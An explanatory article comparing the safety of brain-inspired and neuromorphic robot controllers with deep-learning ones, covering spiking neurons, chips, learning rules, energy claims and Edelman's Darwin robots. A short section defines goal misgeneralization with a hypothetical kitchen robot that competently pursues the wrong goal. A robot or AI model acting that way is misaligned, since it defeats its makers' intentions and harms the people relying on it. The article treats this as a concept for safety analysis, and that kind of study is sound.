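# The safety of neuromorphic and brain-inspired robots compared with deep learning

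## What brain-inspired robots are and how their safety can be judged

A brain-inspired robot is one whose controller, the part that turns sensor readings into movements, copies some feature of a nervous system. Researchers also call these robots neurorobots, and *Neurorobotics* (Krichmar, 2018) defines them as robots whose control follows "some aspect of the brain". One neurorobot navigates a room using a simulated hippocampus, another runs on a chip of artificial neurons, and a few are controlled by living cells in a dish. Some people build them to understand brains, and others to make robots that use less power or keep learning after they leave the laboratory.

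The most capable AI systems come from a different method, deep learning, so it is the natural comparison when asking whether a brain-inspired robot would be safer. Nobody has settled whether either kind of machine is safe. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a survey of where neuroscience and AI might help each other, still lists the design of certifiably safe robots as an open problem.

### How deep learning controls a robot

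A deep-learning controller is an artificial neural network made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. The weights hold everything the network has learned, and engineers set them by a method called gradient descent. They give the network an example, measure how far its output is from the correct one, and calculate whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error. Then they adjust all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error and repeat the process, often millions of times.

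The leading robot controllers of this kind are vision-language-action models, which map what the robot sees and what a person tells it to do onto movements (*Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models*, 2026). The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical one. A network with about 4 billion weights, already trained on pictures and text, processes the camera images and the instruction. A second network takes the first network's output, together with data on the robot's own position, and turns random noise into a sequence of motor commands in four steps. It was trained on recordings of robots at work and first-person recordings of people. During training, gradient descent reduced the gap between the direction the network predicted and the actual direction from the noise to the recorded movement. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents another general-purpose robot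 model, from the company Physical Intelligence.

The weights normally stop changing when training ends. "The model stays frozen," says Daniela Rus, a computer scientist at MIT, in Science News' *More brainlike computers could change AI for the better*. Freezing limits what the robot can learn on the job, but it also means the working robot has the same weights its makers tested.

### Four ways to resemble a brain

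A robot can resemble a brain in its **hardware**. An ordinary computer keeps its memory apart from its processor and uses much of its energy moving data between the two. A neuromorphic chip places memory beside or inside many small processing units that work in parallel. The units usually communicate by spikes, brief pulses that they send only when something has happened. In *The More the Merrier*, Eames, Kannan and colleagues (2026) ran several networks for vision-based robot control at once on Loihi 2, an Intel research chip, using power in the milliwatt range. In simulation, an equivalent network controlled a robot arm as it inserted a plug.

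It can also resemble a brain in its **learning rule**. Gradient descent sends information about the error back through the whole network. In a brain, as far as anyone knows, a connection between two neurons grows stronger or weaker mostly according to the activity at its own two ends, sometimes with a chemical signal that reaches a whole region at once. Engineers call the artificial version local plasticity. Nesbit, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *All On-Board*, used it to teach a Loihi 2 chip to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart. Their circuit sorts the pole's angle and speed into 72 possible states and stores a score for pushing left and for pushing right in each, 144 weights in all. After every push, the chip corrects one score:

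Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the score of action a in state s, r is the reward (positive while the pole stands, negative when it falls), and max Q(s′, a′) is the best score available in the next state. γ, which Nesbit and colleagues set to 0.99, slightly discounts future rewards, and α sets the size of the correction. A "Hebbian" step, which changes a connection's weight according to the joint activity of the units it links, then applies the correction. The chip produced as many successful pole-balancers as an ordinary processor, in half the time and with about a hundredth of the dynamic power. The method's resemblance to a brain is fairly weak, though. The formula is Q-learning, a standard algorithm from 1989, and only the Hebbian step works the way a synapse might.

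A third kind of likeness is in the **architecture**, meaning which parts the controller has and how they connect. The network controlling Darwin VII, a robot from Gerald Edelman's laboratory in California, followed the anatomy of real brains, with pathways running in both directions between regions. It had roughly 20,000 simulated neurons and nearly 500,000 connections, and it learned to associate sights with sounds. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, describes the brain's architecture more abstractly, as a set of large learning systems, such as the cortex, alongside specific reflexes that evolution built into the hypothalamus and brainstem. A robot built this way would learn nearly everything from experience, and a small innate circuit would steer the learning by marking events as good or bad.

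Finally, the **material** itself can be biological. Laboratories grow neurons on a grid of electrodes, convert a robot's sensor readings into electrical pulses for the cells, and convert the cells' firing into motor commands. Because the neurons are real rather than imitated, engineers do not design them.

A machine can have any of these likenesses without the others. Stewart, Leontie and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Robot Control with Intel's Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Hardware*, began with a conventional network for Astrobee, a free-flying robot that NASA uses on the International Space Station. A simulated Astrobee tried movements and earned rewards, and gradient descent adjusted the network's weights to make rewarding movements more likely. The team then converted the trained network into a spiking one, in which a unit sends a message only when its value has changed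 by more than a set threshold. The result runs on a brain-like chip, but any aims it has came from ordinary deep learning. Nesbit and colleagues note that other researchers have run gradient descent itself on the first Loihi chip.

Conversely, brain-inspired software can run on conventional hardware. Numenta, a company that models its software on the columns of the human neocortex, tests its designs on regular digital computers, according to Science News. Stewart and colleagues mention earlier work that trained spiking robot controllers in Isaac Gym, a simulator for graphics processors, but never moved them to a neuromorphic chip.

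| Controller | Runs on | What sets the weights | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotManip | Conventional processors | Gradient descent | Very large layered networks |
| Astrobee controller (Stewart and colleagues) | Neuromorphic chip | Gradient descent, before conversion | Two hidden layers of 64 units |
| Pole-balancer (Nesbit and colleagues) | Neuromorphic chip | Local updates on the chip | A table of 144 scores |
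| Darwin VII | Conventional computers | Local plasticity under built-in values | Simulated brain regions |

Arguments about safety go wrong when they assume that a robot with one of these likenesses has the others. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argue that neuromorphic systems are "harder to freeze, replicate, or inspect" than the systems regulators have in mind, because their weights keep changing as they run. That is a reasonable worry about a robot that learns on the chip, but it does not apply to the converted Astrobee controller, whose weights are fixed after training. It would apply to a deep-learning robot that kept training at work, because the problem comes from continued learning, not from the chip.

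### Where the field came from

Carver Mead, an engineer at Caltech, coined the word "neuromorphic" in the late 1980s for chips whose circuits mimic the structures of a nervous system. The main motive was to save energy. In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), Mead estimated that a brain uses about a billion times less energy per operation than the digital technology of the day. Switching a single transistor took little energy, but charging long wires and using some 10,000 transistors for each operation wasted a lot. Mead proposed using the physics of the device to do the arithmetic. The current through a transistor can rise exponentially with voltage, much as the current through a nerve membrane does, so a circuit can compute with it directly instead of reducing it to ones and zeros and rebuilding multiplication from them. An early product was Misha Mahowald's silicon retina, in which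 each point outputs the difference between its own brightness and a weighted average of its neighbours'.

It is hard to tell much about a robot from the label "neuromorphic" alone, because the term is now used more broadly. Indiveri (2021), in *Introducing 'Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering'*, traces how people came to apply it to purely digital chips, to new kinds of memory device, and then to algorithms; only a few academic groups still pursue Mead's original approach. The subtitle of *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control* (2026) is "Neuromorphic Reinforcement Learning in Conventional Computing", which would have been close to a contradiction in 1990.

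Brain-inspired robots predate neuromorphic chips. In the 1950s the neurologist Grey Walter built two "tortoises" that used a few analogue circuits to steer towards light and free themselves from obstacles (Prescott, Ayers and colleagues, 2016, *Embodied Models and Neurorobotics*). Edelman, a Nobel Prize-winning immunologist, wanted a machine with a body that had to act, so that he could test his theory that experience selects among groups of neurons in a brain roughly as nature selects among animals. His "Darwin" series of brain-based devices introduced realistic brain anatomy and built-in values to the field.

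Deep learning developed alongside neuromorphic engineering. Mead (2022), in *Neuromorphic Engineering*, recalls that the first issue of *Neural Computation*, in 1989, included work on special-purpose silicon and on gradient-trained networks for ordinary computers. Those networks came to dominate the industry. Mead now sees the two lines of work converging, since the makers of deep-learning chips have also found that moving data takes more resources than computing with it.

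### What "safer" means

It is more useful to compare two kinds of controller by what people can know about them, what people can do about them, and what goals they actually pursue than by how many accidents they cause. Accident counts are a poor measure because a robot can behave well for a year and then fail in a new situation.

Interpretability is how far people can work out, from a system's internals, what it has learned and why it acts as it does. If a warehouse robot brakes for no visible reason, and an engineer can trace the braking to a group of units that respond to shadows, the robot is interpretable to that extent. One controller is more interpretable than another if people who study its internals can predict more of its behaviour in situations they have not yet tried, for the same effort. Prescott and colleagues, rating how open different systems are to investigation of their internal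 processes, give a robot model five stars and an awake, free-moving animal one. Such access is only a start, because a person can record every number in a network and still have no idea what the numbers mean.

Controllability is how far people can predict, limit, correct and stop a system's behaviour. A delivery robot is controllable if its operator can forbid it to use the stairs and it still avoids them a month later, after much further learning. A system is more controllable when its limits hold in more situations, corrections last without damaging other skills, and the stop command works every time. The pole-balancer of Nesbit and colleagues includes a small example of a built-in stop. Once its score reaches 500, an inhibitory signal halts the chain of neurons that drives the learning, and training ends.

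Goal misgeneralization happens when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its makers intended. Suppose engineers train a kitchen robot to carry cups to the sink, and in every training kitchen the sink is under the window. In a new kitchen with the sink on the opposite wall, the robot carries each cup carefully to the window and lets go. In an ordinary failure, the robot has the right goal but is bad at reaching it. For example, when Stewart and colleagues sent their simulated Astrobee to random targets, the version on the spiking chip ended up 40 centimetres away on average, compared with 6 centimetres for the original. A controller is less prone to goal misgeneralization if it pursues the wrong goal less often across many unfamiliar settings in which it keeps its skills.

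### Comparing like with like

A controller with 200 neurons is easy to inspect because it is small, whether or not its neurons spike. An engineer can switch off each neuron in turn and watch what the robot does. Comparing such a controller with a vision-language-action model that has billions of weights therefore can't show that spiking networks are transparent. A fair comparison needs systems that do the same task about equally well.

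Few published comparisons do this. Stewart and colleagues found that the spiking chip used about a seventeenth of the energy of a graphics processor, 0.013 joules per decision compared with 0.217. But steering was also worse with the chip, and the graphics processor was a large workstation model. The network had only about 5,400 weights, so it used very little of that processor's capacity.

Rus and colleagues tested their "liquid" networks on a drone. These networks use equations based on the neurons of a tiny worm, along with many of the usual deep-learning techniques. The team trained several networks to fly the drone towards objects in the woods, then moved one of the objects, a red chair, to places such as a patio. Science News reports that a liquid network with 34 neurons and around 12,000 weights did better than a standard network with around 250,000 weights. On that task, the brain-like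 design made the controller smaller, which leaves an inspector less to check. It is unclear whether liquid networks can stay this much smaller on harder tasks. In January 2025 Liquid AI, the company that grew out of this work, announced a liquid network with 7 billion weights that answers written prompts.

Copying the brain can also make a controller bigger than its task requires. Krichmar recalls that audiences used to ask why Darwin VII needed so many neurons when a far smaller network could have produced the same behaviour. The builders used that many because they wanted to preserve the anatomy. A later robot in the series, Darwin X, had about 100,000 neurons, and the team had to invent new methods of analysis to find out why a single one fired. An inspector who cares only about what the robot does would be better off with a plain network that produces the same behaviour.

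Vision-language-action models are meant to handle a far wider range of tasks than any of these brain-inspired controllers can, so for now the fair comparison is usually with a small deep-learning controller, such as the Astrobee network before its conversion. A spiking controller that proves easier to interpret or correct than that network has an advantage at that size, but it may not keep that advantage when both are a thousand times larger.

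## How spiking neurons, neuromorphic chips and the robots that use them work

A unit in a deep-learning network usually keeps nothing from one input to the next, but a spiking neuron keeps a running total of its inputs, so its response depends partly on what arrived a moment earlier. It sends a signal only when the total is high enough. These two features explain why spiking robots can run on so little power and why engineers find them hard to train.

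### A neuron that leaks

Most spiking robots use some version of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, describe it with three equations, which a computer or chip works through at every time step t. In essence they are:

V[t] = τ U[t−1] + W · S_in[t]

S[t] = 1 if V[t] reaches the threshold V_th, otherwise 0

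U[t] = V[t] if the neuron did not fire, or V_reset if it did

V is the running total, called the membrane potential after the voltage across a real neuron's membrane. S_in is 1 when a spike arrives and 0 otherwise, and W is the weight of the connection that carries the spike. U is what remains at the end of the step. The leak, τ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of U carries over to the next step. The neuron works much like a bucket with a hole in the bottom that is emptied each time it fills.

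Suppose that τ is 0.5, the weight is 0.6, the threshold is 1 and the reset value is 0. The potential then depends on how closely the input spikes follow one another:

| Step | V with a spike at every step | V with a spike at every second step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.05, so the neuron fires | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6, after the reset | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.79 |

With a spike at every step, the neuron fires at step 3 and at every third step after that. With a spike at every second step, it never fires. Its potential rises towards 0.8 but can't pass it, because at that level the leak removes as much between spikes as each new spike adds. If the first neuron's input stopped after step 3, both neurons would have received three spikes by step 5, but only the first would have fired, so timing carries information in a spiking network. A unit that only adds up its weighted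 inputs would reach 1.8 in both cases.

The example also shows that small changes to a spiking network usually have no effect but occasionally change its output abruptly. If the weight drops from 0.6 to 0.58, the neuron still fires at step 3 and its output stays the same. If the weight drops to 0.57, the potential at step 3 reaches only 0.9975, so the spike comes one step later.

Robots work with joint angles and torques, so every spiking controller has to convert these to spikes and back. One approach is to represent a number by the rate of spikes. This takes few neurons but is imprecise, as Banerjee, Gava and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Spiking Neurons for Linear Quadratic Regulator Control of Multi-linked Pole*. The usual remedy is to spread the number across a population of neurons, which uses more of the chip and more power. Another approach, used by Huebotter, Lanillos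 and colleagues (2025) in *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning*, is to read the motor command from the membrane potentials of output neurons that never fire. Their networks also run for several internal steps (seven, for example) for each command, because spikes take time to travel through the layers.

### Computing only when something happens

A neuron that receives no spikes has almost nothing to compute, so neuromorphic engineers put processors to sleep until a spike arrives. Oliver Rhodes of the University of Manchester describes this approach, called event-driven processing, in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026). He adds that keeping memory beside the processors restricts which algorithms a chip can run, and that part of the research is finding algorithms that suit this design.

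Event cameras are well suited to such chips. Each pixel in an event camera sends a time-stamped signal only when its own brightness changes, whereas an ordinary camera records the colour of every pixel many times a second, whether or not anything has moved. This removes redundant data and lets the camera handle scenes with both very bright and dark areas well.

An event camera records nothing when both it and the scene are still, which is a problem for a robot looking for a socket. Eames and colleagues faced this problem with their Loihi 2 network for plugging in cables, one of the most ambitious spiking controllers so far. They attached a small motor that shook the camera about 100 times a second, roughly as fast as the tremor of a human eye. The chip could not take in data quickly enough, so they grouped the events into 20-millisecond frames and shrank the picture from 640 by 480 pixels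 to 80 by 80, a forty-eighth of the original. At that resolution the robot could not judge the angle of a socket, so the team kept all the angles fixed.

Event-driven hardware saves more energy when less is happening around it. Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control* describes a chip modelled on the cerebellum, the brain region that coordinates balance and fine movement. The chip ignores routine signals and responds only to unexpected ones. In simulated tests on heart recordings, it flagged irregular beats within a fifth of a heartbeat, with 98% accuracy. A resting patient's heart suits this design well because almost every beat resembles the last. In a robot walking through a crowd, the same chip would be idle far less often and so would save less energy.

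### Digital and analogue chips

Loihi 2 is a digital chip, so it stores the membrane potential as a binary number and calculates the leak arithmetically. An analogue chip uses the physical behaviour of its circuits instead, as Mead originally proposed. In the analogue part of Pulsar, a chip from the company Innatera, a capacitor builds up charge as spikes arrive and slowly loses it when they stop (xpu.pub, 2025). The charge represents the membrane potential, so the chip doesn't have to calculate the leak. Analogue circuits also multiply the spikes by their weights. The chip has digital spiking circuits too, along with a conventional processor and an accelerator for ordinary deep-learning networks.

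No two capacitors in an analogue circuit are quite alike, so the same weights can produce slightly different behaviour on two copies of a chip. In the worked example, a slightly leakier neuron would have fired a step late or not at all. Eames and colleagues found variation on Loihi 2 as well, although a digital chip should avoid this problem. The software that assigns neurons to the chip's cores did not always divide the network in the same way, which shifted the timing of some spikes. These shifts would hardly matter in a simple layered network, but theirs had many components feeding back into one another, and whole stages of the task began at slightly different times. Connecting a probe to record the neurons' activity could also noticeably change the system's behaviour, which is a problem for an inspector who needs the controller to behave the same whether or not anyone is measuring it.

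### How large the systems are

One Loihi 2 chip can simulate about a million neurons, with 8,192 on each of its 128 cores. Intel's largest neuromorphic computer is Hala Point (Pereira, 2024, *Mainstream AI workloads too resource-hungry?*). Intel announced it in April 2024 with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, 1.15 billion neurons and a maximum power of 2,600 watts, in a case the size of a microwave oven. Zhejiang University in China followed in August 2025 with Darwin Monkey, which has 960 of the university's Darwin 3 chips, more than 2 billion neurons and a typical power of about 2,000 watts. Manchester's older SpiNNaker instead runs models of neurons as software on a million small conventional processors, and it needs up to about 100 kilowatts.

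Although these totals look close to biological scale, Hala Point at full power uses roughly ten thousand times as much power per neuron as a human brain, which runs some 86 billion neurons on about 20 watts. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, has made 20 watts a target. According to *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026), Tan wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new chip architecture modelled on the brain, which may or may not be neuromorphic.

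Neuron counts also overstate what a chip can hold, because connections take up space too. The plug-insertion network of Eames and colleagues has about 30,000 neurons, which could in theory fit on four cores but took 250 to 300. These were spread over two or three chips, so each "million-neuron" chip held between 10,000 and 15,000 neurons. Today's spiking robots don't need a system as large as Hala Point, but a controller with the range of a vision-language-action model would need far more chips than you would expect from its neuron count.

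### What the energy claims compare

An energy saving is hard to judge without knowing what the neuromorphic chip was compared with. The cleanest comparison among the robots here comes from Delft University of Technology, where Federico Paredes-Vallés and colleagues flew a drone with a spiking network in 2024. They ran the same network on Intel's first Loihi chip and on a small graphics processor of the kind that drones carry. Running the network took 7 milliwatts on Loihi and 2 watts on the graphics processor, nearly 300 times as much. But both chips also use about a watt just by being switched on. With that included, the totals are 1.007 watts for Loihi and 3 watts for the graphics processor, about three times as much.

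Other comparisons are looser. Eames and colleagues measured 0.88 watts for their network, including 0.67 watts for the computation itself. They also describe it as running in the "sub-milli Watt regime", which is wrong by a factor of nearly a thousand. They had no equivalent network to run on a graphics processor, so they looked up a much simpler program that finds lines in an image and uses about 5 watts on a mobile graphics processor. From this they estimated that a system as complex as theirs would need tens of watts, which may well be right but was not measured.

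Innatera claims up to 500 times lower power than conventional AI processors. Nexithon Technologies' *Innatera Put a 200-Neuron Brain in a Robot Finger* (2026) sensibly treats this figure as an upper limit from a favourable benchmark. Innatera also reports that Pulsar, using a model with a few thousand parameters, identified materials as accurately as an 80-million-parameter model running on graphics processors. Much of that saving must come from using a smaller model, which would also benefit a conventional chip.

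A saving on computation also covers only part of a robot's energy use. Steffen, DeWolf and colleagues (2026), in *A Spiking Neural Architecture for Coordinating Arm and Locomotor Control*, mention an earlier spiking controller that reportedly cut a legged robot's energy use by 96%, from 500 joules to 20 over a two-hour test. Five hundred joules over two hours is an average of 0.07 watts, too little for such a robot to walk, so the figure can only refer to the controller's computation. The motors would have used the same energy either way. The case for neuromorphic chips is stronger in a humanoid that carries a data-centre accelerator, which according to Nexithon Technologies can draw tens to hundreds of watts for computation alone.

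### Four ways to obtain a controller

A spiking network needs weights, and the method used to choose them matters more for safety than the spikes do, because it determines whether anyone wrote down what the robot is supposed to achieve.

If engineers already know the equations of a good controller, they can build those equations out of neurons. Banerjee and colleagues did this for the familiar problem of balancing a pole on a cart. They describe the situation with four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turning. A standard method from control theory then finds the force U that keeps the following cost as low as possible over time:

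J = ∫ (XᵀQX + UᵀRU) dt

X stands for the four numbers, Q sets the penalty for letting the cart drift or the pole tilt, and R sets the penalty for pushing hard. The solution is U = −KX, where K is a list of four multipliers. Banerjee and colleagues used those multipliers as the weights of a spiking neuron whose output rate is roughly proportional to the weighted sum of its input rates. Two neurons are enough to balance the pole. They also used larger populations of neurons for greater precision, in simulation and on Loihi.

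The Neural Engineering Framework extends this idea to more complicated functions. Each neuron in a population responds to a quantity x in its own way, some firing more as x rises and others as it falls. The engineer calculates a set of multipliers d such that

f(x) ≈ d₁a₁(x) + d₂a₂(x) + … + dₙaₙ(x)

where a₁(x) is the activity of the first neuron, and so on. Finding the multipliers is an ordinary curve-fitting problem, which a computer solves once, before the robot moves. Steffen and colleagues built the arm controller of a simulated humanoid this way. The equation they wanted turns the gap between hand and target into torques at four joints, taking account of the arm's posture and inertia. It depends on seven numbers, too many for one population of neurons to represent well. They noticed that the equation splits exactly into three parts, one for each direction in space, with each part depending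 on only five numbers. They gave each part 8,000 neurons.

This is the most attractive of the four methods for safety. Anyone who can read Q and R can tell what the pole-balancer is meant to do, and because it isn't trained, it can't acquire a different purpose through training. But someone has to know the equations, and nobody has them for a task like tidying a kitchen. Banerjee and colleagues assume that the pole is nearly upright, where its motion is simple. Huebotter and colleagues observe that controllers built directly from equations rely on accurate models and often cope badly with real-world effects that the models leave out.

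When the equations are unknown, engineers can train a conventional network and convert it to a spiking one. Steffen and colleagues did this for the humanoid's legs, using an existing network that had learned to walk on flat ground by trial and error in simulation. It has three layers of 128 units, which turn 69 readings and commands into 19 joint positions. Some of its units produce negative numbers, but a neuron can't fire a negative number of spikes. The team therefore replaced each unit with 20 spiking neurons, ten that respond to inputs above zero and ten to inputs below it, and combined their outputs to reproduce the original unit's curve.

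Conversion is never perfect, and in a robot the errors can build up, since each slightly wrong movement changes what the network receives next. The spiking version also adds delays. Steffen and colleagues smoothed the signals between layers over 2 milliseconds, and found that the robot walked worse when they smoothed over more than 5 milliseconds. Within that limit, the humanoid followed almost the same path as before conversion but swayed slightly more. The Astrobee controller lost much more accuracy when converted.

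Engineers can also train a spiking network directly by gradient descent, but the abruptness of the spike makes this difficult. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the error changes when that weight changes slightly. In the worked example, lowering the weight from 0.6 to 0.58 changed nothing, so the gradient there is zero and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. At the exact point where a spike appears or vanishes, the gradient is infinite, which doesn't help either. Engineers therefore replace the true gradient with a surrogate gradient, a function that is finite everywhere and is often a triangle or rectangle centred on the threshold. The network still produces all-or-nothing spikes, but the training calculation assumes that a small push would affect a neuron at 0.9975 and not one at 0.2.

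Huebotter and colleagues used surrogate gradients to train two spiking networks together. One learns to predict how a robot arm will move in response to a command, and the other learns to choose commands. The first network predicts where a chosen command would move the arm, and the gradient of the remaining distance to the target flows back through that prediction to correct the second. On a simulated arm with six joints, the spiking networks performed about as well as conventional networks trained in the same way and had substantially fewer parameters.

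To keep learning stable, many trial-and-error training methods maintain a second copy of the controller and update it slowly, typically by mixing in 0.5% of the new weights each time. *Proxy Target* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) showed that this makes a conventional network's output change smoothly, but a spiking network's output still changes abruptly, which destabilises learning. The researchers replaced the spiking copy with a conventional network that imitates the spiking controller, and performance on a set of simulated movement tasks rose by up to 32%. With this change, networks of simple leaky neurons outperformed their conventional counterparts. The network that scored the controller's actions during training was also conventional. Neither conventional network is part of the finished chip, so an inspector who examines only the chip will not see the network that scored its actions.

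The remaining method, local plasticity, uses no gradient at all. If connections changed only according to the activity at their own two ends, the network would strengthen its habits whether they were good or bad, so most robot versions add a reward signal that reaches every connection at once. This gives the three-factor rule, so called because it combines the activity of the two neurons with a reward:

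Δw = η × R × e

Here Δw is the change in the weight, η is a learning rate, R is the reward and e is a fading record of how much the two neurons have recently been active together. Suppose a robot has a neuron that fires when a target is on its left and another that turns it left. If η is 0.1 and both neurons have just fired, so that e is 0.5, a turn that earns a reward of 1 strengthens the connection by 0.05. A turn that brings a punishment of −1 weakens it by the same amount, and without a reward or punishment the connection doesn't change. A late reward has less effect because e has faded by then.

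The rule needs little enough computation to run on the chip while the robot works, which makes it the most brain-like of the four and the one that raises the most questions about control. Its weakness is that the same reward signal goes to the whole network, so a neuron that happened to be active when the robot did well is credited even if it did not contribute. This noise grows with the number of neurons. Xu and colleagues say such rules have limited performance on complex tasks, and Huebotter and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about robots with many joints.

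Gradient descent therefore produced most of the learned parts of the larger spiking robots, either directly or through conversion. In a typical example, Eames and colleagues built a plug-insertion system. They trained the part that recognises sockets by gradient descent and the part that pushes in the plug by reinforcement learning, and designed the rest by hand. The trained parts of such a robot acquire their goals in the same way as those of a deep-learning robot.

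### What the robots have done

Reports about spiking robots often fail to distinguish between a real robot with a simulated chip, a real chip with a simulated robot, and a real chip controlling a real robot. Only the last shows that the whole system works. The four systems below differ greatly in how much was real rather than simulated.

| System | Neurons | Power | Speed | Result | What was real |
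|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug insertion (Eames and colleagues) | About 30,000 | 0.88 W | 88 ms per step | Simulated arm reached the socket in 68% of trials; real arm inserted the plug in 70% | The chip and the arm, but mostly not together |
| Walking and drawing humanoid (Steffen and colleagues) | 25,550 for the arm, about 7,700 for walking | Not measured | 1,000 updates per simulated second | 16 successful reaches in 15 seconds | Nothing; simulation only |
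| Fingertip (Nexithon Technologies) | About 200 | A 25th of a conventional neural processor's | – | 98% accuracy on four materials | Finger and chip |
| Delft drone | 28,800 for vision | 1.007 W, including 7 mW for the network | 200 updates per second | Hovered, landed and flew sideways on command | Drone and chip |

The plug-insertion robot has to find the right socket among four, move the plug above it and push it in. A sheet of 6,400 neurons directs the robot's attention. Active neurons in the sheet support their neighbours and suppress all the others, so only one patch of activity remains, corresponding to one socket. A classifier then identifies that socket. If it is the wrong one, a single neuron, which Eames and colleagues call the "condition of dissatisfaction", fires and collapses the patch. A second sheet of neurons stores the patch's location and prevents it from forming there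 again, so the robot's attention moves to another socket. When the classifier identifies the right socket, a different neuron ends the search and releases the circuit that lowers the arm.

This design makes the robot easier to understand because individual neurons have known functions. An engineer who sees the dissatisfaction neuron fire knows that the robot has just rejected a socket. But the design needed 104 hand-tuned settings, 34 of them for the attention sheet alone. With the wrong values, a new patch would fail to form or one patch would spread across the entire sheet. Eames and colleagues concluded that larger systems of this kind will have to regulate themselves, which would presumably make them somewhat harder to understand.

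The tests on Loihi 2 used recorded camera data, with no robot attached. The 88 milliseconds in the table is the time for one step, and a decision takes many steps. Identifying the first socket took five to six seconds, and rejecting it and identifying another took seven to nine more. For the simulated arm, the team ran the network as ordinary software and counted a trial as successful if the plug touched the edge of the correct socket, without simulating the insertion. The real arm also used software instead of Loihi 2, except for the final push, which ran on a first-generation Loihi chip. It worked with simplified sockets that left 2 millimetres to spare on each side, and each attempt took about a minute. Conventional systems have done the visual part of such tasks with perfect or nearly perfect success.

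Steffen and colleagues simulated a Unitree H1, a full-sized commercial humanoid robot. It walks along a path, stops, draws a figure 8 in the air with its right arm, and walks on. A model of the basal ganglia, brain structures that help to select actions, switches between walking and drawing. Its output neurons suppress both activities by default, and the one with the higher score escapes suppression. This is sensible for a robot because its resting state is to do nothing. However, the scores follow the experimenters' schedule, so the robot carries out a sequence that people chose. It also can't yet keep its balance while drawing, so the simulation pins its pelvis in place.

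Steffen and colleagues also plotted the walking network's spikes alongside the robot's gait and saw no obvious correlation. When they silenced a random half of the groups of neurons, the walking stopped at once. This shows that the network was driving the gait, but not how it did so, even though they knew every weight in it.

The fingertip is a much simpler, commercial device. Analog Devices built the finger, and Innatera supplied the Pulsar chip inside it. According to Nexithon Technologies, Innatera said in October 2026 that the network can tell paper, plastic, foam and wood apart as the finger slides over them. The network only classifies surfaces and does not decide how the hand moves, so a mistake would matter only if a controller used the wrong classification.

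The Delft drone comes closest to a complete spiking robot. An event camera faced the ground, and the onboard Loihi chip used its signals to estimate the drone's motion and then produce flight commands. The team trained the vision network by gradient descent on recordings from a real event camera. They developed the single-layer controller in a simulator with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes many slightly different versions, keeps those that fly best and varies them again. The controller then worked on the real drone. A person still set the speed and direction that the network had to match.

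## Robots with simulated brains and built-in values

Unlike the Delft drone, Edelman's brain-based devices received no commands about where to go. They moved around a room and learned from their own senses which objects to approach, guided by a few preferences their builders had wired in. Their architecture resembles a brain's, and they show in detail how to build values into a robot.

### Selection instead of instruction

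Edelman's *Neural Darwinism* (1993) starts from two observations. The first is that animals of one species behave in much the same way, although the fine wiring of their brains varies far more than any engineered machine could tolerate. The second is that the world does not come divided into labelled objects, so a newborn animal has to form its own categories before it can follow rules about objects.

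Edelman's answer, the theory of neuronal group selection, treats the variation as useful. As a brain develops, it forms many slightly different circuits, each a group of hundreds to thousands of closely connected neurons. Experience then strengthens the connections of groups whose activity led to useful behaviour and weakens others. A successful group becomes more likely to respond next time, but it doesn't reproduce as it would in natural selection. Brain regions also constantly exchange signals in both directions, which Edelman calls reentry, and this links the sight of an object to its sound or feel.

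The theory requires some way to determine which behaviour counts as useful. The robots use a value system, a small built-in circuit that responds to important events by sending a signal widely through the simulated brain, changing how fast connections are modified. Animals evolved equivalent circuits, but a robot's builders choose which events trigger its value system. *Synthetic Neural Modeling Applied to a Real-World Artifact*, published by Edelman and colleagues in 1992, describes an early example called Darwin IV, which learned to sort coloured blocks after touching them with a "snout" that sensed how well they conducted electricity.

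### How Darwin VII learned to avoid blobs

Darwin VII had a wheeled base 16 inches across, a camera, two microphones and a gripper. It moved around a black-walled enclosure scattered with 6-centimetre metal blocks. Blocks with stripes on top conducted electricity well and gave off a 3.9 kHz tone when the robot was near. Blocks with white blobs conducted it poorly and gave off a 3.3 kHz tone. The team arbitrarily decided that high conductivity would "taste" good and low conductivity bad.

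*Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (Edelman, 2007) describes a robot whose simulated brain had 18 areas. Each simulated neuron, or unit, was a number between 0 and 1 that represented the average activity of about 100 real neurons over a fifth of a second, rather than individual spikes. A cluster of up to 12 ordinary computers updated the whole network about five times a second and sent commands to the robot by radio.

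An encounter with a block went like this:

1. The camera image, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, reached a visual area whose units responded to blobs, horizontal lines or vertical lines. They passed signals to a sheet of 28 by 28 units modelled on the inferotemporal cortex, a region that responds differently to different kinds of object. Sound took a separate route to a simulated auditory cortex.
2. Two small motor areas competed, one for approach and one for avoidance. The robot acted when the activity of one exceeded that of the other by more than 0.3. At first, sights and sounds were too weak to cause this, so the robot picked up good and bad blocks equally often.
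3. The gripper measured the block's conductivity. Fixed connections carried a good taste to the approach area and a bad taste to the avoidance area. Either taste also activated the value system, which had just four units.
4. The value system sent out a signal that built up for about a second and faded within two. During that time, the connections from the visual and auditory areas to the motor areas changed faster.
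5. After enough encounters, the sight of blobs could activate the avoidance area without any taste, and the robot backed away before touching the block.

The learning rule, following Edelman's description of it (the printed formula leaves out the sending unit), is in essence:

Δc = V × [ η × s_j × B(s_i) − ε × (c − c₀) ]

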